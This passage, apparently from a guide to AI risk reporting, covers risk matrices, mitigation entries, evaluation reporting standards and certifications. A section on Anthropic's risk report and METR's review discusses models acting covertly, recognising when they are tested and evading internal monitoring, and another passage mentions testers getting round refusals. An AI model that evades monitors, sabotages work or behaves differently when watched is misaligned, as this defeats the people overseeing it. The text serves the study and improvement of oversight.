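If a matrix meets all three conditions, every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column must be green. Each of those cells includes risks whose likelihood or severity is close to zero, so the product of the two is also close to zero. On a three-by-three matrix with equal bands, the lowest likelihood band runs from zero to one third, so a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale would be green. Most safety managers would colour that cell yellow or red instead, which would break one of the conditions.

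The bands are also too coarse to show how much a mitigation reduces a risk. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, assessors commonly score a risk again after introducing a control, to demonstrate that the control works. On the accounting firm's grid, a filter that cuts A's likelihood by 95% saves €9.50 a day, yet A still scores 3 because its likelihood was already in the lowest band. Reducing B's likelihood from 0.3 to 0.09 would save only €1.05 a day but lower B's score from 3 to 2, so a manager rewarded for lowering scores would spend the money on B.

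Assessors can interpret even the inputs differently when the consequences are uncertain. For example, nine in ten leaked tax files might cost €50 each and the tenth €99,550, so that the average is still €10,000. An assessor who goes by the typical leak would rate the severity 1, and one who goes by the average would rate it 3.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, repeats Cox's list of limitations but argues that matrices help people in a workshop to discuss risks, stay on track and concentrate on the highest priorities. Talbot thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In another article, Talbot objects that critics study badly defined matrices without the information people put into them. Talbot compares this to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which does not show how people use the drug.

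Better definitions do fix part of the problem. Suppose the firm makes each band ten times as high as the one below, leaves no band open-ended, and adds the band numbers instead of multiplying them. Likelihoods from 0.001 to 0.01 score 1, those up to 0.1 score 2 and those up to 1 score 3. Losses from €1 to €10 score 1, and each tenfold increase adds a point, up to 5 for losses between €10,000 and €100,000. Risk A now correctly ranks above risk B, with a score of 1 + 5 = 6 against 3 + 1 = 4. When two scores on this grid differ by two points or more, the higher-scoring risk always has the higher expected loss. Risks with closer scores may still be in the wrong order, and somebody still has to guess the likelihood of rare disasters.

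The benefits Talbot describes also go mainly to the people who attend the workshop. They have heard why a colleague thought a leak was unlikely, whereas someone who reads the published report sees only the cell where the risk was placed. Cox's objections therefore apply more strongly to a grid in a risk report than to one used in a workshop. A report can still use a grid as an index if it also gives the likelihood and the loss behind each score.

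Some critics would rather put effort into checking controls than into scoring risks. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, advises assessors to stop debating whether a probability deserves a 3 or a 4 and instead map possible accidents, identify the controls that matter most and make sure those controls are adequate and reliable. The advice suits the company's business, but the worked example supports it. The firm would need years of records to reduce its uncertainty about rare leaks by much, but it could test in an afternoon whether the filter stops 20% or 95% of them.

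### What a mitigation entry should contain

A useful entry states which scenario the mitigation addresses, whether it is in force, who is responsible for it, what evidence there is that it works, how it is known to fail and how much risk remains. An entry for the accounting firm's filter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The assistant emails a client's tax file to the wrong person |
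| In force | Since 3 March, for all email that the assistant sends; it does not cover links to shared files |
| Owner | The office manager, who checks the blocked messages every Friday |
| Evidence | The filter stopped 180 of 200 deliberately misaddressed files in a test on 1 March |
| Known failures | It misses strangers whose addresses closely resemble a client's; a software update disabled it on 12 and 13 April |
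| Residual risk | About €1 per working day for email, if real mistakes resemble the test; unknown for shared links |

Readers can judge whether a mitigation could work if the report ties it to a scenario. They learn very little from "staff training" listed under privacy. But if the report lists staff training as the measure against the assistant emailing tax files to the wrong person, they can ask whether it would help, since staff may never see the emails the assistant sends.

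Whether a mitigation is in force can be hard to establish, even for the company that runs it. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 report. The blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company also revised its earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons that are not novel. During the eleven-month gap, a tick beside "bioweapon classifiers" would have been accurate only for conversations with the public.

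The share of a risk that a mitigation removes is its effectiveness multiplied by its coverage. If the accounting firm's filter stops 95% of misdirected files but checks only 80% of what the assistant sends, it prevents 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the leaks, assuming the mistakes are evenly spread. The residual risk is then €2.40 a day instead of €0.50, and A is again larger than B. An entry should therefore give the users, channels, product versions and dates that the mitigation covers.

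The owner is the person or team responsible for keeping the measure working. AI products often involve several companies, so the entry also needs to show which company has to act. For example, GitHub's filter for copied code may not help a customer who assumes GitHub has switched it on when GitHub leaves that choice to the customer. Naming a role is usually enough, and the entry stays correct for longer than if it named an employee.

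Evidence should include the size of the test as well as the result. If the filter had stopped 18 files out of 20, the success rate would also be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%, and the firm still could not tell whether A or B was larger. With 180 out of 200, the plausible range narrows to 85% to 93%, which is just narrow enough for the firm to conclude that A is smaller than B for email. Both ranges assume that the test files resemble the mistakes the assistant makes in use. When there is no evidence, the entry should record that, as Credo AI did for GitHub's filter.

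Companies may leave out known failures because a list of them looks bad and the details can help an attacker. But a company that reports no failures may not be looking for them. Anthropic's August report does include some. In one incident, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, unrestricted agents (AI models that act on their own) ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. If the details of a weakness would help an attacker, the developer can publish a general description and give the rest to a regulator or reviewer.

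The last field should also cover any new risk that the mitigation creates. For example, the accounting firm's filter might hold back genuine invoices, so that clients pay late. Most of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed leave this out. The exceptions include frameworks from the New South Wales government and the Dutch organisation ECP.

Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that catching almost every dangerous request for biological information means blocking many harmless ones, enough that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are. He considered the tradeoff worthwhile. A biologist choosing between AI products might disagree, but to decide, they need to know how often each one blocks harmless requests.

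### Anthropic's report and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a much harder test of these ideas than an invoice filter, because it deals with catastrophes that have not happened. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. These reports set out threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July.

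One of its main subjects is misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, and noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support the February rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, had judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

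Anthropic based the August rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Several concern the models' aims. For example, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had not discovered. Others concern safeguards, which include monitoring the models' work inside the company, restricting what they can access, and reviewing the changes they propose to software. Anthropic thought these safeguards likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment that it had not discovered.

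The report includes much of what a mitigation entry needs. Anthropic divided its claims about safeguards by scenario, separating internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats. It described its monitoring in detail, along with tests of that monitoring and its limitations. It also listed ways its overall conclusion could be wrong. For instance, the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believed, or might recognise more often than it realised that they were being tested.

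On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

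The reason a risk is low matters, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model has harmful aims, that it could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that the safeguards fail.

| | Harmful aims | Capable | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X, current model | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
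| Developer Y, current model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Developer X, next model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Developer Y, next model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

Both developers could truthfully report the same low risk today. When each trains a more capable model, the risk at X becomes 80 times as high, and the risk at Y rises by 60%. Real safeguards may also weaken as models become better at evading them, so the risk at Y could rise by more than the table shows. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company is closer to X than to Y, and its rating could go out of date with the next large improvement in its models. This could happen soon, because METR separately found in November that Anthropic's development had sped up.

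A template can require the writer to state which factor keeps the risk low and what would change the rating. For example, an entry might rate the risk as low because the models cannot yet sabotage work without detection, and require a new assessment before the company uses any model that passes a named test. A careful reader can work out some of this from the eight claims in Anthropic's report, but could work out none of it from a single word such as "low" in a summary table.

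In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR objected to parts of the reasoning and questioned whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to reveal misalignment.

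METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this section of the February report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the equivalent section of the August report. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Over a year of reviews, METR repeatedly found the evidence too weak to support the conclusion, even when it thought the conclusion was probably right.

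Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not measure the risk independently. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and its comments led METR to make only minor changes that did not change the conclusions. The review's criticisms are more persuasive than its agreement, because Anthropic had reason to welcome METR's endorsement but could have blocked the criticisms.

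Anthropic's executives have defended their approach in replies to other critics and reviews. In a reply to one critic, Amodei cited the company's strong biological safeguards and said it had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for weapons. This evidence concerns a different danger, because a classifier that stops people from misusing a model for weapons does not restrain a misaligned model working inside the company.

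Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded to METR's November findings on the speed of AI development. In the statement, which ETV Bharat published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the details could help other developers move faster and so increase the danger. This argument is weaker for evidence about safeguards, because examples of failed monitoring do not help a competitor train a better model. They might help someone evade the monitoring, but Anthropic could still publish how often it failed and how seriously.

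## Reporting evaluations

METR's reviewers could read Anthropic's internal report before judging its claims. Most readers of a risk report see only a test score, which by itself is weak evidence about risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. The company's earlier o1 model also scored 59%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this work. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the two sets of results:

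| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

The easier version may have been saturated, meaning that good and better models score about the same. The harder version also makes lucky guesses less likely. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random has a 20% chance of being right if exactly one option is correct. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 3%.

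The answer format may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but a reader who did not know the test could not tell how much the format mattered.

A score also means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemistry and biology, so readers could see that it had improved on those models but couldn't judge how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven, though, because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

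### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what readers need to know about benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody misuse chemistry or biology. Reed, McCaslin, Righetti and others published the first version in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard does not cover red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

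Three criteria concern threat relevance. The developer has to name the capability that the test measures and the relevant threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model and what help they would need. The report should also include a sample question and answer, and state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. Readers can then judge how relevant the test is to the threat. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a skill, but passing is weak evidence that it has the skill, because the real task may be much harder.

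Nine criteria cover test construction and marking. The developer must state how many questions there were, what form the answers took, who wrote the answer key and whether anybody checked it. Six of the nine criteria apply only to open-ended questions. If people marked the answers, the report should describe the markers, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another AI model marked them, the report should identify the model, describe its instructions and state whether anybody compared its marks with those of human experts. These details let readers check whether a high score reflects good answers or lenient marking.

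Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or allowing it more time. Under three criteria, the developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and what elicitation it did. With this information, readers can tell whether a model was unable to answer or refused to. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the rest correctly scores 50%, but it might score close to 100% for somebody who found a way round the refusals.

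Readers also need these details to interpret comparisons between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but accepts that they may need to word the instructions differently for each model to find out what it can do. Scores obtained with different instructions can therefore still be a fair comparison of two models at their best, provided that the evaluator tried equally hard with both.

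The three performance criteria cover the average or best score, the margin of error and number of runs, and any results under other conditions, such as with and without web search. Readers can use them to check whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce. The number of runs matters especially when a developer reports the best score, because the best of fifty runs will usually be higher than the best of five.

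Five criteria deal with baselines. If the developer compares the model with people, it must report who they were, how they scored, how long they had and what they could look up. Otherwise it must explain why there is no human comparison and offer another reference point. These details help readers relate the model's score to human skill and check whether the comparison was fair. Hurried experts without internet access, for example, would score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing each model only with the previous one can make it look less dangerous, because every release can seem like a small step even after the models have overtaken the experts.

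The last five criteria concern interpretation. The developer has to state what it concluded about the risk, how much each test contributed, and what results would have changed that conclusion. Readers can then check whether the conclusion follows from the results or whether the company would have reached it anyway. The developer should also state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, because a safety team that gets them the night before a launch has little chance of delaying it. Finally, it should predict how much the model might improve in the coming months and describe any serious disagreement.

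For each criterion, reviewers give a report one point if it satisfies the criterion, half a point if it contains only the minimum information, and nothing otherwise. They count only what is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that readers would have to look up in another paper.

STREAM grades measure the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full marks for a complete description of a bad test, from which readers could see that the test was bad, and close to zero for a two-line summary of an excellent one. High marks are therefore not evidence that a model is safe. Reviewers also depend on the developer's honesty, because they cannot tell from a report whether it omits an awkward disagreement or a failed attempt.

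### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. For most tests, two researchers graded the reporting separately. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the grades to the companies for comment.

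They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. For 16 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information about at least one test. For eight of those 16, at least one report gave everything STREAM requires. No report met the other seven even in part.

These totals combine the best reporting from all three companies, and each report did worse on its own. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

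The companies also left out different information. All three used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A reader needs both to judge whether a model is better than the experts. The companies could add missing details like these with little work, since the paper that introduced a test often includes the number of questions and the human scores.

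The seven criteria that no report met may be harder to satisfy. They include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI had internal thresholds for results that would suggest a dangerous capability. But neither company explained in its report what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

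Three documents are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little about these tests to compare. The typical report in spring 2025 was therefore probably worse than these three. The researchers also graded against a standard they had helped to write, and they accept that others might grade some items differently.

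### Reporting since then

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the comparison for newer models. Later studies are broader but describe each test in less detail.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documents on five leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, along with 100 model cards from the website Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. They then used an automated method to score 50 models for transparency, giving a quarter of the weight to safety evaluation. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Scores like these cannot show whether reporting has improved since spring 2025, because they measure coverage of a much wider range of subjects, and a company can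 cover every subject and still omit the margin of error.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study from that year and covers AI benchmarks in general. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

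Developers reported fewer of the basic settings for their tests than outsiders did. In 180 cases, Reuel and colleagues had results for the same model on the same benchmark from both the developer and somebody else. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The true gap could be smaller, because some developers may have published the settings somewhere that the researchers' software did not capture. Even so, a reader who finds a developer's score on a public list usually cannot repeat the test from the information given there.

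It is also rare for a second party to publish a result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, although a broader count in the same paper puts the share at 7.2%. The 5% cut-off does not adjust for test size. On a test with 33 questions, one answer changes the score by three percentage points, so two honest evaluators could easily differ by that much.

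Reuel and colleagues built a website that presents each result in two ways. Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, and other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A template could do the same by putting a short explanation first and the full settings in an appendix, so that buyers can skip the details that outside researchers need.

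### What 20 correct answers out of 33 can show

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions. Suppose a model answers 20 of the 33 correctly, and its developer decided beforehand that a score of 70% would be cause for concern. Its score is 61%, so the developer reports that the model is below the threshold.

The 33 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that the developer could have used, and a different sample would have produced a different score. A confidence interval gives a range for the model's success rate on questions of that kind. One common method is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the ends of the interval are

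(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 20/33 and *n* = 33, the interval runs from about 44% to 75%. The threshold of 70% lies inside it. The developer can truthfully write that the model scored below the threshold, but has not shown that the model's ability is below it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 70% would get 20 or fewer answers right about one time in six.

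| Correct answers | Score | 95% interval | Is the whole interval below 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 33 | 52% | 35% to 67% | Yes |
| 20 of 33 | 61% | 44% to 75% | No |
| 200 of 330 | 61% | 55% to 66% | Yes |

On the short test, the whole interval would fall below the threshold only if the model got 17 or fewer answers right. On a test ten times as long, the original score of 61% would be low enough. Running the short test ten times would not have the same effect, because repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but add no new questions.

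The threshold may be uncertain too. If 70% is the average score of a few experts, another group of experts might have averaged 60% or 80%. The developer should then give an interval for the experts' average as well as for the model's score.

Confidence intervals are also useful for comparing models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends them for almost all evaluations. In its example, one model gets 83 out of 100 questions right and another gets 87. The interval for the first runs from 74% to 89%, so the second may not be better. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can often detect smaller differences by comparing their answers question by question than by comparing the two intervals.

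Readers need to check what the error bars on a chart represent. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed 95% confidence intervals on one chart and standard errors on another. Standard error bars are about half as long as 95% intervals for the same data. CAISI labelled both charts, but a reader who skipped the labels would think the second set of results was much more precise than it is.

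A confidence interval accounts only for the random error from sampling questions. If the model refused to answer or had poor instructions, the whole interval may be too low. If the questions have little to do with the danger, even a narrow interval is weak evidence about it. STREAM therefore requires the other details as well. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs a relevant test, a serious attempt at elicitation and an interval that lies entirely below the threshold.

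### Withheld details and attestation

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Some questions contain dangerous knowledge, and a full description of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help others do the same. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the answers. This problem is known as contamination.

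The ISED post suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would learn how the evaluators created and checked the questions, perhaps with some harmless invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer would get a full account of any weaknesses so it could fix them.

To detect contamination, the post recommends keeping a large share of the questions private and comparing a model's scores on the published and private questions. If a model gets 85% of the published questions right but only 60% of equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the published questions in training.

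A developer that keeps a test private can usually still publish one question from it. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test, and that the developer can black out the sensitive parts. Readers would still see whether the model had to recall a fact, plan a series of steps or find a mistake.

When a developer cannot publish a detail, STREAM allows an attestation instead. The developer states in its report that it has shared the information with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party signs a public statement about what it saw and checked. For example, an institute might confirm that a developer's undisclosed elicitation methods followed good practice. Reviewers then treat the missing detail as reported.

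The value of an attestation depends on the checking behind it. A developer's statement that it shared its results with a government institute is not an attestation, because the institute may have disagreed with the results or never read them. A reviewer who saw only a summary cannot confirm how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities. A template should therefore have fields for what the developer withheld and why, who examined the withheld material, what they had access to and what they concluded. The conclusion will not always be favourable, as METR's review of Anthropic's August report showed.

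Security is a poor reason for withholding everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers report the results of chemical and biological evaluations in varying detail, and that some withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. But publishing the number of questions, the margin of error, the markers' qualifications and the time allowed for the experts would rarely help anyone build a weapon. STREAM's designers also asked biosecurity experts and company staff to identify risky criteria, then changed or removed those criteria. Some developers may have commercial reasons for keeping elicitation methods secret, but an independent party could check these too.

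### Who ran the test, and under what conditions

STREAM covers the test in detail but includes little about the testers' relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for this information, which can be published separately or added to a system card. The template is based on 25 earlier papers and was refined through interviews with ten experts. The paper also grades 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025, on a scale of 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information).

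| Part of the card | What it records | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system tested, the purpose and the type of test | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the testers could use, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose and paid the testers, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
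| Review | Independent checks, contact details and ways to correct mistakes | 1.10 |

The card also requires the writer to justify the main choices and to state assumptions and limitations throughout. As with STREAM, the grades measure only what the writer disclosed. A report that stated and justified the lack of any independent review could get full marks for that part.

The two lowest grades are for the facts that readers need most when a test finds nothing. Suppose two reports both conclude that a model showed no dangerous capability. The testers for the first had three days, used the public version with its safeguards active and needed the developer's permission to publish. The testers for the second had six weeks, a version without safeguards and a contract that guaranteed publication. Only the second result is very reassuring, but a reader who sees only the conclusions cannot tell them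 apart. The same details matter for outside assessors who work inside a company, since they may have excellent access but less independence.

Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned the testers' expertise, but only seven specified the resources that the testers had, and only three covered the selection of testers, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the testers. Reporting also varied within companies, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all parts of the template.

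Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only two required or recommended disclosing the testers' access and resources, and that eight covered the integrity of the process. The experts they interviewed said that developers grant outside testers access voluntarily, and that commercial pressure to release a model quickly can cut the testing short. Testers may also worry that they will lose future access if they publish an unflattering account of these conditions, which is a reason to make the fields compulsory.

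Readers cannot easily verify the claims in a completed card, such as a statement that testers had six weeks. Filling in the card also takes time that a small organisation might rather spend on testing, but most fields are quick to complete because the testers already know who paid them, which version they used and when they started.

None of the 20 reports stated when its results would expire. Staufer and colleagues want testers to name the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training, new components or a different use. A field listing these changes would help buyers spot outdated scores, such as the one for OpenAI's original Codex model in Credo AI's GitHub Copilot profile.

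## Reporting certifications and legal compliance

Buyers short of time often turn to the compliance section of a risk report. It is usually a list of laws and standards with a tick beside each, but the ticks can mean very different things. The AI Risk Profile, for example, covers both SOC 2 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For SOC 2, an outside accountant examines a company's controls. No outside body certifies that a whole company complies with the GDPR, so that tick usually depends on the company's own reading of the law.

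### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. Its compliance section might contain five entries that look equally official:

| Entry | Who checks | Against what | What stays unknown about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own claim: "We follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework" | The developer | Voluntary guidance, as the developer understands it | Whether an outsider would agree |
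| Legal declaration: EU declaration of conformity | Usually the developer, which takes legal responsibility | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Whether a regulator would agree, and how much risk remains |
| Management-system certificate: ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work | How accurately and fairly the software ranks people |
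| Product certificate | An independent body that examines the product | Technical requirements for that type of product | Risks outside those requirements, and the effect of later changes |
| Audit opinion: SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm | Criteria for security and related matters | Whether the rankings are any good |

NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, so a company can claim to follow it after doing very little. A template can make such claims easier to check by asking for a scorecard, which lists each requirement with a yes or no beside it. Sherman and Eisenberg recommend scorecards for reports meant to show compliance with a particular regulation. The developer still assesses itself, but a sceptical reader can question specific answers.

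ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. An organisation that wants to be certified to it must set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. Bogucka and colleagues note that it must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, including their human rights, legal position and life opportunities. An auditor from the certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records.

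An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks for a process for finding and handling bias, but the standard sets no limit on the bias itself. If one developer's software shortlists men slightly more often than equally qualified women, and another's shows a difference ten times as large, both developers could in principle hold certificates, provided each had assessed the problem and dealt with it under its own rules. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, yet this did not prevent the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers. An auditor who samples an organisation's procedures may never check which conversations a particular filter covers.

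SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For instance, the accountant might test whether the company closes former employees' accounts by picking 25 of them and looking up when each person lost access.

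A SOC 2 audit results in an opinion, which can be favourable or come with reservations, so "SOC 2 certified" is misleading. The report may also exclude suppliers, such as the cloud company whose servers run the model. Companies usually show the full document only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so a public risk report should give at least the SOC 2 report's type, period, subjects covered, exclusions and any reservations. Even a SOC 2 report with no reservations is weak evidence about most AI risks, because a model can give dangerous advice even if its server is very secure.

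Product certificates provide more direct evidence about the risk of a particular system than other certificates do, because an assessor has examined the product. Medical software is the main example. In the EU, a company that sells software for detecting tumours on scans generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The certificate covers only the purpose the manufacturer stated. If that purpose is limited to adults, a hospital that uses the software on children cannot rely on the certificate.

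### CE marking and the European delay

Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must sign an EU declaration of conformity and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act's requirements, and lists the standards the developer used and any notified body involved. The developer then adds the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and phone chargers.

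For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the developer assesses its own system, although many buyers will assume that an outsider has tested any product with this marking. The main exception is systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, which may need assessment by a notified body. The declaration is still worth more than a marketing claim, because a named person signs it and the authorities can demand the evidence behind it.

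CE marking under the AI Act is still rare because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some AI products, such as the tumour software, already carry a CE marking under medical device law, which is easy to mistake for proof of compliance with the AI Act. A general-purpose model sold on its own will not carry the marking even after 2027, because the Act requires it for high-risk systems and regulates general-purpose models separately.

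Late technical standards were a major cause of the delay. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers need a standard to turn that into something they can test. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, became the first to reach public consultation, and they adopted faster procedures to try to finish the main standards by late 2026.

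Once a standard is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply replace such a standard, because it helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

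For now, the recruitment developer's most accurate entry would be "High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027; no declaration signed", perhaps with a scorecard of the requirements the developer believes it already meets. "EU AI Act compliant" would suggest someone had completed an assessment the law does not yet require.

### Replacing the bare line

The line "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" leaves out nearly everything a buyer needs. A full entry for the invented recruitment developer might look like this:

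| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard and version | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
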